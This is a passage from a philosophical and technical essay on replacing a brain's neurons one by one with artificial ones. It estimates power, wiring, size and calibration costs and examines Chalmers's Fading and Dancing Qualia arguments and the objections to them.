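Supplying power is also difficult. *Real-time, neural signal processing for high-density brain-implantable devices* explains that smaller implants need a more concentrated beam of wireless energy, while safety standards limit how much of that energy the tissue may absorb. Batteries take up space and run out.

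### Synapses and wiring

Nearly all of these figures are for neurons without synapses. Artificial neurons need artificial synapses to link them, as Live Science points out in its article on the Northwestern device. A common estimate is that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, more than 1,000 per neuron.

A rough calculation suggests that the links alone could use as much power as an entire living brain, about 20 watts. Charging a wire on a chip to send a pulse takes about 0.2 picojoules per millimetre at 1 volt. If each of the 100 trillion connections had its own 1-millimetre wire and carried one pulse a second, the wires would use 20 watts, and many real connections are far longer. Engineers could save energy by letting wires branch and by lowering the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter.

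Artificial neurons could also share wires. Electronic signals travel so much faster than spikes that one wire can serve many artificial neurons. When a neuron fires, the chip sends out that neuron's address, and circuits at the other end look up which synapses the spike should affect. This saves a great deal of wire but adds the work of sending and looking up addresses. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes a 37-bit address. If each neuron fired once per second, the system would have to send about 3.2 trillion bits of addresses per second.

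Cables in a data centre could carry that much, but radio links between implants can carry far less. *An asynchronous wireless network for capturing event-driven data* (2024) describes a network meant for thousands of tiny chips, which save bandwidth by transmitting only when something happens, much as neurons do.

Neuromorphic computers, which imitate networks of spiking neurons in hardware, give a better idea of the total power needed because their power figures include synapses and communication. *Simple Cortical and Thalamic Neuron Models for Digital Arithmetic Circuit Implementation* describes a chip with a million neurons and 256 million synapses that uses 63 milliwatts. Matching the brain's neurons would take 86,000 of these chips and 5.4 kilowatts, but they would have only about a fifth of the brain's synapses. Matching the synapses would take about 390,000 chips and 25 kilowatts.

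Two of the largest neuromorphic machines are Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, from 2025. Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2.6 kilowatts. Darwin Monkey has about 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses and draws about 2 kilowatts. Either machine would draw around 2 megawatts if scaled up to 100 trillion synapses.

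| Device | Published figure | Power when scaled to a human brain | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state neuron (2019) | 139 nanowatts at 240 spikes a second | 12 kilowatts | Synapses, active dendrites, communication |
| Silicon neuron (2024) | 1.6 femtojoules per spike | 41 watts at top speed | Synapses, learning, communication |
| Ion-electronic neuron (2025) | About 1 milliwatt at 1,000 spikes a second | 86 megawatts | Synapses, learning, long-distance communication |
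| Perovskite neuron (2025) | 20 to 60 picojoules per spike | 2 to 5 watts at one spike a second | Everything but the firing pulse |
| Million-neuron chip | 63 milliwatts per chip | 25 kilowatts, matching synapses | Chemical signals, detailed neurons, links between chips |
| Hala Point and Darwin Monkey | 2 to 2.6 kilowatts per machine | About 2 megawatts, matching synapses | Chemical signals, any link to living cells |

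The most comprehensive estimates are all far above the brain's 20 watts. But electronics has closed thousandfold gaps like this one before, and a machine outside the body could use more power than a brain does.

### Fitting it into a skull

*Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation*, a 2026 review, considers scattering wireless chips through the cortex. It calls for chips of about 0.001 cubic millimetres or less, so that a thousand of them displace about a cubic millimetre of tissue. At that upper size, 86 billion chips, roughly one for each neuron in a human brain, would fill about 86 litres, while the brain itself has a volume of about 1.3 litres.

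This gap is smaller than it sounds. Dividing the brain's volume by its number of neurons gives each neuron a cube about 25 micrometres across, including its share of the synapses, glia and wiring. The chips in the review are about 100 micrometres across, so they would have to shrink to a quarter of that width. They would also have to do much more, because they now only sense or stimulate nearby cells.

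Electronic neurons can already be much smaller if they don't have to work alone in tissue. The 1.6-femtojoule neuron covers 34 square micrometres, so 86 billion would cover about 2.9 square metres of silicon. Stacked in layers a twentieth of a millimetre thick, that silicon would take up roughly a tenth of the brain's volume, not counting synapses. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) describes a neuron that takes up the space of one transistor, compared with tens to hundreds in conventional designs. It uses silver, which is not readily compatible with standard chip manufacturing, and the team next plans to connect large numbers of these neurons.

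### Calibration, surgery and repair

A substitute for a particular neuron needs that neuron's settings. To get them, Abu-Hassan and colleagues recorded from inside a living cell while injecting a varying current, then searched for values of about 30 settings that reproduced just under a second of the recording. The resulting model predicted the voltage of a hippocampal neuron with 94% to 95.5% agreement in the two tests they describe in detail. Its spikes matched less well, scoring 29% and 43% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match. Some of that mismatch may be noise, since a living neuron's spikes also shift between identical trials.

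If calibrating one neuron took an hour, calibrating 86 billion one at a time would take almost 10 million years. A million machines working in parallel would need about 10 years, and the neurons they had already measured would keep changing during that time. Wiley and Koene imagine self-calibrating devices that could all work at once, each observing its own neuron, but nobody has built one.

Saving power can make calibration harder. *Simple Cortical and Thalamic Neuron Models* notes that analog neurons can run on a few nanowatts but have manufacturing differences and are sensitive to temperature, whereas digital ones are more uniform and usually need more power. In the ion-electronic neuron, for example, a 0.2-volt change in input takes the firing rate from 0.06 to 2,860 spikes a second. If the rate rises by a constant percentage for each extra millivolt, an error of 10 millivolts would change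 it by about 70%. Li and colleagues found that the operating voltage varied from device to device.

A factory could at least use one design for many types of neuron. In *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* (2025), Midya, Pawar and colleagues adjusted one kind of device to match the irregularity of firing in three areas of monkey cortex. But matching the statistics of a type of neuron is much easier than matching one cell's response to each input, and someone would still have to choose the settings. Midya and colleagues think hardware emulation of a whole brain is unlikely in the near future.

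Surgery is at an even earlier stage. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on threads that a robot inserts into the cortex. In 2025 a team led by Columbia University described a chip for the brain's surface that has 65,536 electrodes and can record from 1,024 of them at a time. None of these electrodes replaces a neuron. A robot that replaced one neuron every second without a break would need about 2,700 years to replace a whole brain.

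By then most of the early devices would have failed. Suppose a substitute lasts 100 years on average, which would be excellent for an implant. With 86 billion in place, about 2.4 million would fail every day. By one well-known estimate, an adult cortex loses about 85,000 neurons a day. The brain might cope for years, but unless someone could replace or reprogram the failed devices, the losses would eventually reach the thresholds that apply to dead neurons. Li and colleagues ran their device for 300 million spikes, which is equivalent to less than 10 years at one spike a second.

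### Why the middle may be harder than the end

Power, volume and the number of failures rise roughly in proportion to f. The number of connections between living and artificial neurons doesn't.

If surgeons replace a fraction f of a brain's neurons at random, the chance that a given connection runs from an artificial neuron to a living one is f(1 − f), and the chance that it runs the other way is the same. The share of connections that are mixed is therefore 2f(1 − f). This is about 2% at f = 0.01 and 50% at f = 0.5, and it falls to zero at f = 1.

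Connections between a living neuron and an artificial one are probably the most awkward kind to build. Each needs a converter at the right spot on the living cell. In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons discard such converters once the neurons on both sides are artificial. In a brain with 100 trillion connections, about 2 trillion would need converters if 1% of the neurons were artificial, and 50 trillion if half were. A completely artificial brain would need them only at the several million nerve fibres where it met the body.

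Whether this makes the middle the hardest stage depends on how much power converters use compared with everything else. Suppose a full set of substitutes uses 1 unit of power, and converters on every connection would use 4. The total is then f + 4 × 2f(1 − f), which peaks at about 2.5 when f is around 0.56 and falls to 1 when the last living neuron is replaced. If converters on every connection would use less than half a unit, the total keeps rising until f = 1.

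Installing converters would take more work than the 50% figure suggests. If surgeons replace neurons one at a time, every connection in the brain is mixed from when they replace the neuron at one end until they replace the neuron at the other. Over the whole procedure, they would have to install about 100 trillion converters and later remove them all.

Replacing whole regions at once would avoid most of this, because both ends of any connection inside a region would become artificial together. Suppose 80% of a neuron's connections stay within its own region, as tracing studies roughly suggest for areas of monkey cortex. If surgeons replace regions at random, the mixed share is 0.2 × 2f(1 − f), which peaks at 10% when f = 0.5. Replacing one side of the brain and then the other would need even fewer converters. The main bridge between the hemispheres has about 200 million axons, and each would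 need one converter where it crossed, however many synapses it formed on the other side.

The disadvantage of replacing a whole region is that it removes all the living cells that might have compensated for errors there. If the artificial region fails, the patient loses whatever functions that region performed. Regional replacement therefore needs far fewer converters than random replacement but puts function at greater risk.

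### Whole-brain models of worms and flies

Researchers have some direct evidence about f = 1 from computer models of small animals, in which every neuron is artificial from the start.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. In 2024 a Chinese team published BAAIWorm, a simulation that links detailed models of 136 of these neurons to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. The map doesn't include the strengths of the connections, so the team had to adjust them to match recorded activity.

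The worm's nervous system still hasn't been reproduced after forty years, mainly because researchers don't know enough about what each neuron does. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and found that the map of their connections predicted the responses of other neurons rather poorly, partly because some signals travel outside synapses. None of the difficulties of scaling up can explain the delay. For example, 302 solid-state neurons at 139 nanowatts each would draw only about 42 microwatts.

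In 2024, a large collaboration published a map of the adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity reached the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. They also simulated antenna grooming. About nine in ten of the predictions they checked agreed with experiments on living flies.

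That is a strikingly good result for such a crude model, and it is evidence that a substitute can be useful without copying every detail of a neuron. But the tests mostly covered which neurons respond to which stimulus in short pathways from sensation to movement. The model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them. The model also doesn't learn, and it leaves out hormones, most chemical signals outside synapses, and differences in how individual neurons fire.

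In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the fly brain model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed. The model's output selected actions such as walking and turning, while separate controllers moved the legs. In a real fly the nerve cord handles much of the leg control, so the demonstration shows less about the whole nervous system than the video might suggest.

These models test the endpoint of replacement but not the gradual process of getting there. Their simulated neurons don't have to work beside living ones, so they need no converters, and the computer doesn't have to fit inside a fly or stay cool enough for its tissue. The models also don't carry over a particular fly's habits or memories. The map came from a dead animal, and researchers compared the model's behaviour with that of other flies. A perfect fly simulation would be strong evidence that a fly's brain can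 work at f = 1, but it wouldn't show that a living fly could get there one neuron at a time. Likewise, a peak in difficulty at f = 0.5 wouldn't be evidence against building a brain all at once from a scan.

### Impractical or impossible in principle?

Chalmers accepts that neural replacement might be technologically impossible, but he says there is no reason to think the laws of nature forbid it. He considers the possibility that a silicon substitute might never fit in the space available, and replies that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems. Someone who relied on the lack of space would have to say that organizational invariance holds only for those systems, which seems arbitrary. If a chip's size has nothing to do with whether a system is conscious, it gives no reason to reject the principle.

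This seems right, and it means that nothing in the power table counts against the consciousness claim. A brain that needed 2 megawatts and filled a warehouse could still be a functional isomorph of a person. Chalmers similarly says, in the version with homunculi, that if they don't fit in the head, they can be normal-sized and work outside it, linked to the body by radio.

The reply doesn't support the feasibility claim if that claim is about replacing a living person's neurons inside the skull, where heat and volume matter. Moving the substitutes outside would solve both problems, but near f = 0.5, trillions of connections would have to link them to the living half of the brain. The reply also doesn't justify the inference from existing devices, because a cochlear implant's success shows nothing about how to cool or calibrate 86 billion artificial neurons, even if both are possible in principle.

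Physics doesn't seem to rule out scaling up to a whole brain. At body temperature, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses had to erase 1,000 bits a second, the minimum power would be 0.3 milliwatts. A living brain takes up 1.3 litres and runs on 20 watts, which shows that those limits can be met, but it is made of neurons and glia. If Cao is right that few materials could do everything a neuron does, a substitute that met the same limits might have to be very much like a living cell.

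## If behaviour stayed the same throughout, could consciousness fade unnoticed?

If engineers overcame all these difficulties and could make a silicon chip that did exactly what any given neuron does, surgeons could gradually replace all of a person's neurons without changing anything the person said or did. The person's reports would be the same with or without experience, so they couldn't show whether consciousness had survived. Chalmers tries to settle the question by asking what it would be like to be the person halfway through the replacement.

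### The Fading Qualia argument

Chalmers begins by supposing that organizational invariance is false, then argues that this has consequences that are very hard to believe. The steps are roughly these, with the person called Dave, as in Mogensen's version:

1. Dave is conscious. Robot is a silicon functional isomorph of Dave and has no experience at all.
2. A series of brains runs from Dave to Robot, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the brain before it. All of them are functional isomorphs of Dave.
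3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either fade gradually or stop abruptly.
4. It is very implausible that replacing a single neuron could abruptly end a rich experience.
5. If experience fades, then someone partway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, is conscious and rational but badly wrong about his own experience.
6. A rational conscious being whose mind is working properly could not be that wrong.
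7. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers rules out consciousness stopping abruptly, mainly because that would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any other. Most of the debate has been about Joe, his imagined person partway through the replacement, whose experience has faded but whose behaviour is unchanged.

Chalmers illustrates how wrong Joe would be with an example set at a basketball game. Dave sees players in bright red and yellow, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. In the same seat, Joe sees washed-out pink where Dave sees red, hears only a distant rumble and feels a very mild twinge. Several shades of red that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. Yet Joe exclaims over the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise. If beliefs depend on how a mind functions, Joe sincerely believes everything he says, because he functions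 just as Dave does.

When experience fades in ordinary life, abilities change with it. Someone who is falling asleep has dimmer experiences, reacts more slowly, and doesn't usually believe they are wide awake. A dog presumably has a less rich experience of colour than a person, and is worse at telling colours apart. Joe's experience would fade while his abilities stayed the same, and Chalmers thinks we have good reason to doubt that consciousness behaves like this.

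Chalmers accepts that one can coherently describe a person like Joe. He argues only that the laws of nature probably don't allow such a person to exist, and he presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. An opponent can still hold that Joe could exist, but Chalmers wants them to see what that view implies.

Chalmers objects to the case of Joe itself, and his objection would be the same if surgeons had produced Joe in a single operation. The argument therefore doesn't need the premise that one more chip never makes a difference, which is why he denies that it is a sorites.

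The conclusion still depends on a full isomorph being possible, but if one is, the argument applies whatever the isomorph is made of. Chalmers imagines homunculi replacing the neurons, then each doing the work of several and keeping written records, until a single homunculus is updating a huge set of marks on paper. He concludes that if the causal organization survives, that system has experiences too, though they are not the homunculus's own. Some readers will find this harder to believe than that Joe is wrong about his headache, and they could reasonably treat it as a reason to doubt one of the steps in the argument.

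### Searle's patient, who cannot speak up

In one outcome Searle imagined, a patient's experience shrinks to nothing while their behaviour stays the same. Unlike Joe, this patient knows what is happening. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice answer, "I see a red object in front of me."

If this could happen, Chalmers could not object that a rational being had made an enormous mistake, because the patient knows exactly what is going on. He replies instead that nothing in the brain's activity could amount to the patient's new thoughts, such as amazement or a wish to cry out. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done in an unaltered brain, where they help to produce thoughts about a nice basketball game, and the chips are doing just what the missing neurons would have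 done. The new thoughts would therefore have to exist independently of the brain's activity, which only a very strong kind of dualist would accept.

This seems right, as long as the substitutes are perfect. People occasionally wake during surgery, paralysed by drugs and unable to tell anyone, but their brains are working differently from the brain of someone contentedly watching a game, so they are not functional isomorphs of that person. Joe could not end up in Searle's nightmare because his substitutes are perfect, though a patient with imperfect chips might.

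The reply creates a problem for Chalmers, though, because he has argued that what Joe believes depends on how Joe's brain functions, whatever happens to his experience. So if Joe's experience did fade, his beliefs about it would stay the same, and we shouldn't expect him to notice. Chalmers therefore can't rule out fading on the grounds that Joe would notice it. He has to show that experience doesn't fade while beliefs about it stay the same.

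### The Dancing Qualia argument

Even if the fading argument works, it doesn't show that Robot's experiences are like Dave's. Robot might see blue where Dave sees red. People partway along the series would then have experiences between the two. These could be as vivid and finely distinguished as Dave's, so nobody in the series would be badly wrong about their own experiences. Chalmers uses a second argument to rule this out.

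He considers the brains at f = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which makes ten steps from red to blue. Ten differences too small to notice could not add up to the difference between red and blue. So at least one step, which replaces a tenth of the brain, must change the experience enough that a person who had both experiences would notice the difference.

Suppose that surgeons install the chips for that tenth as a backup circuit beside the living tissue, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. The patient stares at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. The apple looks red, then blue, then red again, so the colours "dance". But the two circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so the patient never remarks on the change or even pauses. Chalmers finds this much harder to accept than Joe's mistake, because the change is large and sudden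 and the patient is paying full attention. He applies the same reasoning to a switch between vivid and faint experience, which would provide a second argument against a Robot with no experience.

The switch could control somewhat more than a tenth of the brain, but not much more. If it controlled half, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Chalmers thinks 20% or 25% might be acceptable. The share also determines how large a change the argument fails to rule out. With ten steps, silicon could still shift a person's experience by up to ten unnoticeable amounts, perhaps from a dark red to a slightly darker one. With a switch over 25% of the brain, there are four steps, so the shift could be at most four unnoticeable amounts. If colour experience depends mainly on a small area of visual cortex, a switch over that area alone could produce the whole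 change at once.

The argument therefore bears directly on partial replacement, but the tenth that changes experience needn't be the first. Experience might stay the same up to f = 0.6 and change between 0.6 and 0.7, in which case the patient with the switch would already have a mostly silicon brain. So even if organizational invariance were false, a volunteer whose brain was otherwise entirely living could switch one tenth of it between neurons and silicon with no change in experience.

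Chalmers adds that if Dancing Qualia were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time. The molecules in our neurons constantly change while the neurons keep doing the same job, so if experience depended on such details, the colours we experience might be shifting without our noticing. But people who think biology matters needn't think that every molecule matters. They might say that experience depends on the general electrochemical character of neurons, which is preserved when one protein molecule replaces another but not when a chip replaces the cell. They would dispute Chalmers's view that function is the only principled place to draw the line.

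A more direct criticism concerns the patient's failure to notice. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel compares it to an illusion. Someone with good eyesight looks at a red tree through a device that turns all the red light green. They call the tree green because their eyes receive the same light a green tree would have sent. Similarly, suppose one part of the brain forms judgements about experience and another part, now silicon, used to produce experiences of red. The chips send the judging part the same signals as before, so it reaches the same judgement.

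Surgeons could instead put the switch on the judging part itself. Schwitzgebel argues that the patient would then lack the concepts or memories needed to register the difference. Something similar may happen when a person blinks and fails to notice that a shade of maroon looks very slightly different afterwards. Schwitzgebel admits that the change from red to blue is far bigger, but the explanation for missing it could be the same. His smaller complaint is that a brain with a backup circuit and a switch doesn't have quite the same organization as a brain without them.

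Chalmers originally thought the dancing argument was stronger, but by 2010, as Mogensen points out, he had come to put more weight on the fading argument. One reason to agree with him may be that the dancing argument depends on memory. To notice that an apple has changed colour, a person has to compare how it looks now with a memory of how it looked a moment ago, and nothing in the patient's memory would register a difference. Joe, in the fading argument, doesn't have to compare anything, because he is wrong about what he is experiencing right now.

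### Should we trust Joe?

Both arguments rely on the claim that rational conscious beings with unimpaired minds aren't badly wrong about their experience. Schwitzgebel objects that gradual replacement may be just the kind of case where we should expect reports about experience to fail. The chips are designed to produce the same reports whether or not any experience remains, so the reports can't be evidence either way.

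Schwitzgebel then asks whom the argument is supposed to persuade. Someone who isn't sure that Robot is conscious must already doubt Robot's insistence that it is, or they wouldn't need an argument. But Joe says the same things for what may be the same reasons, and somewhere along the series there are people only slightly less artificial than a brain with no experience. One could start by trusting Dave and extend that trust towards Robot, or start by doubting Robot and extend that doubt towards Dave. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer one direction, and no obvious place to stop in either.

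Chalmers has a reason to expect more of Joe than of Robot. He claims that conscious beings judge their own experience accurately, and Joe is conscious by hypothesis, while Robot is not. But Chalmers then needs evidence that the claim holds for conscious beings whose brains are partly silicon, and this evidence doesn't exist. Everyone whose judgements about their own experience have ever seemed reliable had a brain made of neurons. We would expect the same record whether conscious beings judged their experience accurately whatever they were made of, or only when they were made of neurons. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the record doesn't favour either hypothesis, just as the circuit's performance didn't show whether it contained 20 perfect devices or 20 dummies.

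Block, in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, makes a similar point using a theory he doesn't believe. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. Few neuroscientists take this seriously, but Block doesn't think Chalmers's thought experiment refutes it. A supporter could reply that microtubules were at work in every known case of accurate introspection. Joe has lost many of his, so it wouldn't be surprising if his introspection had stopped working. Block himself holds the vaguer view that experience depends on something about our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character, and he would defend it in the same way.

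Chalmers's best response is probably that his rule is simpler, because a law linking experience to function needs no extra clause about neurons. Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant to treat Dave, Joe and Robot alike. But anyone who doubts that Robot is conscious already suspects that nature is less simple on this point, so an appeal to simplicity is unlikely to persuade them much.

### Is there anything wrong with Joe?

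Chalmers restricts his claim to beings with no "functional pathology", meaning that nothing in their minds has malfunctioned. Block thinks this restriction hides the real disagreement. In one sense, Joe is healthy, because every part of his brain affects the others just as it does in Dave. But one normal function of an experience of pink is to make a person believe they are experiencing pink, and Joe's makes him believe he is experiencing bright red. If that counts as a malfunction, Chalmers's claim doesn't apply to him.

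To deny that Joe is malfunctioning, Chalmers would have to define malfunction purely by cause and effect among the parts of the brain, leaving experience out. Block objects that only someone who already thought that experience follows function would have a reason to prefer that definition. Replacing the definition with a list of things that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, doesn't help, because someone still has to decide whether Joe's condition belongs on the list.

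This objection seems largely right. It shows that Joe's good health can't be used as independent evidence that he is impossible, though it doesn't show that he is possible. Mogensen also finds the complaint understandable, but he thinks something bizarre is plainly going on in Joe's case and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument. A repair would have to explain what is so bad about Joe's error without assuming that a mind that functions normally must be right about its experience.

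### Blind patients who say they can see

Real people can be badly wrong about their own minds. In Anton syndrome, patients who have gone blind, usually from strokes that damaged the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, deny that they are blind. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but insisted she could see, and gave invented accounts of her surroundings.

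Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, discusses a patient, H.S., whose doctor tested her claims that she could see. He hid his face behind a black fan and asked whether she could see it. She said she could, and that he had a bit of a tan. When he opened and shut a pair of scissors, she guessed what they were, presumably from the sound. He then silently hid them under the table, and she described the handles and blades and said she was seeing them.

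Whether H.S. is much like Joe depends on what she was experiencing. The most common explanation is that patients like her have some kind of visual experience, perhaps vivid mental imagery, and mistake it for sight. If so, they are wrong that they can see but right that they are having a visual experience, so they are not much like Joe. Macpherson thinks it more likely that they have no visual experience at all and unknowingly make up their reports. In a different condition, Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost their sight have detailed hallucinations, but in one study 82% said they always knew at once that what they saw wasn't real. So visual experiences aren't enough to convince a blind person that they can see. H.S.'s descriptions also shifted with what she heard and with the doctor's leading questions. If her experience had been changing like that, she would probably have found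 it disturbing, and she didn't seem to. Macpherson calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

Chalmers replies that these patients are no longer fully rational, and that once the processes that form beliefs break down, a person might believe anything, whereas Joe reasons as well as Dave does. How well this reply works depends partly on what causes the denial, which nobody knows. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* lists memory loss or confusion as one possible explanation, which would support Chalmers. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours damage to the connections between brain areas. In that case, patients might misjudge their sight mainly because they no longer receive the right information, which seems closer to Joe's situation.

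Block discusses a related condition in which patients paralysed on one side say they are moving an arm when they can see that it isn't moving. He accepts that these patients are irrational in some ways. For example, they fall when they try to walk because they don't realize a leg is paralysed. But he argues that reasoning and experience depend on different mechanisms, so the link between them could fail while both went on working normally.

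The comparison with Joe can also favour Chalmers's opponents. The woman who walked into objects kept believing that she could see despite constant evidence that she couldn't, which takes something like irrationality. Joe never walks into anything, and every test confirms what he believes about his eyesight, so he could be mistaken while reasoning perfectly well from everything available to him.

Still, Anton syndrome is not an example of what Chalmers says can't happen, because these patients' brains clearly aren't functioning normally. No patient could provide an obvious example. Doctors recognize Anton syndrome because patients fail vision tests, but someone whose experience had faded with no effect on function would pass every test, so nobody would diagnose them. The lack of known cases is therefore very weak evidence that there are none.

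Suppose surgeons replace only the neurons that handle vision. If silicon can't support experience, the patient might have no visual experience while still hearing, feeling and thinking as before, and would sincerely say that they could see. This resembles Anton syndrome, a real condition in which blind people believe they can see. Mogensen thinks those who hold that consciousness requires biology can avoid this implication, but notes that Chalmers would need to explain why the imagined case is much harder to accept than the real one.

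### The cost of accepting Joe

If Joe is possible, how does anyone know that they aren't in his position? Macpherson examines an argument like this, which she draws from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Suppose a state with no feeling in it could do everything that pain does, including making a person believe that they are in pain. Shoemaker asked what right we would then have to reject the suggestion that we have no feelings ourselves. Since we clearly know that we have feelings, he concluded that such a state is impossible.

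This gives Chalmers some support that doesn't depend on a record of accurate reports from people with living brains, but it isn't decisive. Macpherson argues that successful introspection differs in kind from introspection that goes wrong, even if the person is equally convinced either way. On her view, someone having an experience can know they are having it, even though a being without the experience would make the same claim with the same confidence. Someone who accepts this can allow that Joe is possible without doubting their own headache. But they have to accept that confidence isn't what separates knowing from being mistaken, which many people will find uncomfortable.

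### If the premise holds, and if it doesn't

Suppose we set aside sudden loss and assume that experience in a half-replaced brain must be vivid, faded or absent. The claim that rational, unimpaired conscious beings can't be badly wrong about their experience then implies organizational invariance about whether a system is conscious, so nobody can consistently be more confident of the claim than of the principle. Someone might start out 80% sure of the claim but only 50% sure that Robot would be conscious. To be consistent, they could raise the second figure to 80%, lower the first to 50%, or settle somewhere in between. Chalmers recommends moving up, while Block and Schwitzgebel argue that the evidence for the claim was never good enough to justify this.

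If the claim about self-knowledge is true and the substitutes are exact, Robot is conscious, and so is everyone between Dave and Robot. Joe's red is as vivid as Dave's, and experience doesn't dim at any value of f. Real devices are not exact, so the argument doesn't show that they would preserve experience. For example, speech sounds robotic through a new cochlear implant, and the user says so, because both the signal and the user's responses to it have changed.

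If the claim is false, the argument fails, but it doesn't follow that silicon brains lack experience. Schwitzgebel thinks there is a better argument that consciousness doesn't require a biology just like ours. He argues that behaviourally sophisticated aliens probably exist somewhere and probably differ from us in the details of how they are built, and that it would be strange luck if only we were conscious. He doesn't think this shows that silicon chips would be enough for consciousness.

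If conscious people can be badly wrong about their experience when a chip replaces the tissue that used to produce it, a patient's testimony would be less reliable even before every neuron had been replaced. A patient whose visual cortex was silicon and whose other neurons were all alive would say that an apple looked as red as ever, but we would have little reason to treat that report as evidence that the patient still experienced red.

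## Could consciousness stop at a tipping point, or have no exact point of loss?

The Fading Qualia argument relies on the case of Joe, who is halfway through replacement and badly wrong about his own dimmed experience. But nobody would ever have to be in Joe's position if experience could stay vivid until it stopped, or if there is no fact about exactly when it stopped.

### Chalmers's case against a sudden end

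Chalmers gives several reasons to think that replacing one neuron couldn't end a vivid experience. Any cut-off, such as 50% or 25% living neurons, would be arbitrary. If there were a critical neuron, surgeons could also replace it bit by bit, and swapping a few molecules would then end everything the person was experiencing. And if they could switch between that neuron and its chip, they could turn the person's experience on and off.

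The blinking may be less strange than it sounds. Mogensen notes that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We would not expect to notice such gaps, because we would have no experience during them.

Chalmers mainly argues that in every known fundamental law, one quantity depends on another without jumps. Some systems do respond dramatically to small changes, but he thinks their responses are continuous, though very steep. Suppose vividness depended on s, the share of neurons that are living, according to the formula 1/(1 + e^(−1000(s − 0.5))). Vividness would be over 99.99% at s = 0.51 and under 0.01% at s = 0.49, which would look like a sudden drop on a graph of the whole range. But about 1.7 billion neurons would be replaced between those two points, and no single replacement would lower vividness by more than about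 three billionths. Some of the people along the way would have half-faded experience and so would be in Joe's position.

Chalmers adds that steep responses usually come from many gradual ones acting together, and that continuous laws cannot combine to produce a jump. A sudden end to experience would therefore need a new kind of fundamental law.

### An equation with a tipping point

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, accept that continuous equations describe continuous change, but reply that what usually matters about a system is the steady state it settles into, since it spends most of its time there. At a bifurcation, a very slight change in a parameter can make steady states appear or vanish abruptly.

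The Transmitter's *the missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* gives a familiar example. As an experimenter injects more current into a neuron, its voltage rises gradually at first. Past a certain current, the neuron abruptly starts firing at a regular rate. Only nonlinear systems, in which effects are not proportional to causes, can change abruptly in this way.

Sebastián and Martínez apply the idea to experience with this equation:

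dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

H is the vividness of a person's experience, and dH/dt is the rate at which it changes. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, but it must be a rescaled count because it can be negative. When L is negative, the first term pulls vividness down towards zero. The H³ term makes vividness reinforce itself, and the H⁵ term stops it from growing without limit.

In a steady state, dH/dt is zero. One such state is H = 0, with no experience at all. To find the others, divide the right-hand side by H and set the result to zero, which gives L + H² − H⁴ = 0. This is a quadratic equation in H², with the solution:

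H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2

The plus sign gives a vivid steady state, in which H falls from 1 at L = 0 to about 0.71 at L = −1/4. When L is below −1/4, the number under the square root is negative, so the vivid state no longer exists and H = 0 is the only steady state.

When L is between −1/4 and 0, both the vivid state and H = 0 are stable, and the minus sign gives the dividing line between them. At L = −0.2, for example, the vivid state is at about 0.85 and the dividing line at about 0.53. H moves to 0.85 if it starts above 0.53 and falls to 0 if it starts below. The system's final state therefore depends on its history.

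To apply this to replacement, suppose L = 0.75 − 2f, where f is again the replaced fraction. The numbers 0.75 and 2 are arbitrary choices that put the tipping point at f = 0.5. The table gives the steady vividness as a percentage of its value in a fully living brain, first as surgeons replace neurons and then as they put living ones back.

| Replaced fraction f | L | Vividness while f is rising | Vividness while f is falling again |
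|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | 79% | 0% |
| 0.49 | −0.23 | 65% | 0% |
| 0.51 | −0.27 | 0% | 0% |

The patient loses experience at f = 0.5, but restoring the last neuron doesn't bring it back. The surgeons have to return to f = 0.375 by putting back almost 11 billion living neurons. This weakens Chalmers's complaint about blinking, because a switch on the critical neuron could turn experience off but not back on.

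The equation still produces a patient like Joe, however. Just before the tipping point, vividness has already fallen to 58% of normal, but the patient's reports haven't changed. A different equation, in which vividness declines less before the tipping point, could avoid most of this dimming.

### What would have to be true for the equation to apply

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this. They say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. Their argument reveals a gap in Chalmers's dilemma if the equation really describes a sudden loss, but it doesn't show that sudden loss is likely.

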